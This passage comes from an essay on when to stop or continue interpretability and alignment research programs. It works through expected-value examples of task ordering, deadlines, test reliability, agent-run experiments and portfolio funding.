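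Strict reviews don't suit all research. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) cites work by Manso, in which short-term rewards and strict termination can work well for improving a known technology, but people looking for something entirely new need long horizons and tolerance for early failure. Much interpretability research is exploratory in this way. A funder can still tolerate failure without continuing a failed project. If researchers know that they will keep their salaries and move to a new project, they have less reason to defend the old one.

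Reviews determine when the team decides whether to stop, but the team still has to choose what to learn first. Steinhardt advises starting with the part that provides the most information per unit of time, which depends on both how likely the part is to fail and how long it takes. People often summarize this as doing the riskiest part first, but that leaves out how long the part takes.

One of his examples is a project that needs two tasks to succeed. Task A takes 12 hours and succeeds 90% of the time, and task B takes 2 hours and succeeds 65% of the time. In an interpretability version, with months instead of hours, A could be training a large interpretability tool and B could be testing whether a small version's readings beat a linear probe. Starting with A takes $12 + 0.9 \times 2 = 13.8$ months on average, because the team skips B if A fails. Starting with B takes $2 + 0.65 \times 12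 = 9.8$ months on average.

This calculation assumes that a failure shows only at the end of a task. Steinhardt's other method assumes that it could show at any moment. For a task that takes time $T$ and succeeds with probability $p$, the failure rate is

$$\lambda = \frac{\ln(1/p)}{T}$$

The team should start with the task that has the highest rate. B's rate is about 0.215 per month and A's is about 0.009, so both methods rank B first. The methods can give different rankings when the choice is closer. In another of his examples, one task takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, and the other takes four hours and succeeds 40% of the time. The first method ranks the short, safe task higher, and the second ranks the long, risky one slightly higher.

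Better still, the team can look for a quick way to test whether a part will work before building it properly. Steinhardt suggests replacing a difficult component with a version that cheats, for instance by using answers that won't be available in practice. If the system fails even with the cheating version, there is no point in building the real one. In "AxBench", choosing autoencoder items with labeled examples was a similar test, and the result suggested that better labels alone would not fix steering for the concepts tested.

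### What is different about alignment

A method for checking advanced AI is of little use if it arrives after the systems it was meant for. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the program's results will come too late. Success is then worth 50 on average instead of 100, so the next stage is worth its cost of 5 only if the approach has more than a 10% chance of being sound. With that threshold, the team should stop after one failure. MIRI's 2020 decision partly reflected such a deadline. Deadlines favor faster programs, so a funder should estimate the chance of being late separately for each program.

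Success is also harder to measure, because researchers have few examples of models that they know to be deceptive, which makes tests less reliable. If a sound program fails 40% of the time instead of 20%, each failure multiplies the odds that the program is sound by only 4/7. The chance that it is sound falls from 20% to 12.5%, then 7.5%, then 4.5%, so stopping takes three failures instead of two. Poor tests are therefore a reason to hesitate, even when a deadline is a reason to stop sooner. When both apply, it may be better to spend money on a better test than on another stage.

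Only a handful of teams work on some methods, so one team's decision to stop can end a program everywhere. There may also be few qualified judges who neither compete with the work nor depend on it. Someone from a neighboring field, such as statistics or software testing, could apply a numerical pass mark without being an expert on the method. When the last team stops, a funder could pay one person to maintain the code and data, which would make the work much cheaper to restart.

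AI agents can now run many interpretability experiments, which lowers the cost of gathering evidence. The second test in the example was worth up to 2. If it costs 3 when people run it and 0.5 when agents do, using agents makes it worth running, and the team can wait for the result before funding the next stage.

But agents also make it easy to run tests until one succeeds. If an unsound program has a 30% chance of passing each test, it has an 83% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests. The rule should therefore set the number of tests in advance and count every result. Twenty failures found by the same agent, with the same tools and instructions, may also be little more evidence than one failure.

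### Projects, teams and portfolios

A project's stopping rule can be strict because a researcher who stops loses only a few weeks and can then try something else. If the project failed, we have learned that one version of an idea didn't work.

A team deciding whether to leave a whole program should look for failures across several projects, preferably with different tools and for different reasons. It should also count results from other groups, as Google DeepMind did with sparse autoencoders. For example, the team might decide to leave if it has tried four projects using at least two different methods and none has beaten its baseline after a year. The team also has to consider whether its members would be more useful elsewhere, so it can have good reason to leave a program that others should continue.

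A funder doesn't need every program to succeed, so it can support some that most reviewers would reject. In another study, Goldstein and Kearney found that ARPA-E's program directors tended to choose proposals on which experts disagreed, without a significant loss in short-term performance. In *Exploit or Explore?*, a study of how scientific labs allocate resources, simulated labs that did not explore produced substantially less work and received fewer citations. A funder worried by Ngo's objection could reserve part of the budget for researchers who have to make successful predictions but don't have to explain their work's path to impact.

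The funder's calculation also changes when programs have the same goal. Suppose ten independent programs have each failed one test, so each has a 6.7% chance of being sound. The next stage costs 5 per program and a success is worth 100, so each program has a positive expected gain on its own. But if one success is enough, a second adds nothing. Funding all ten costs 50 and gives about a 50% chance of at least one success, which is worth 50, so the funder gains nothing on average. The fifth program adds 5.06 to the expected value, but the sixth adds only 4.72, which is less than its cost, so the funder should stop at five. Those five should have different weaknesses, because otherwise a single faulty tool or mistaken assumption could make them all fail.
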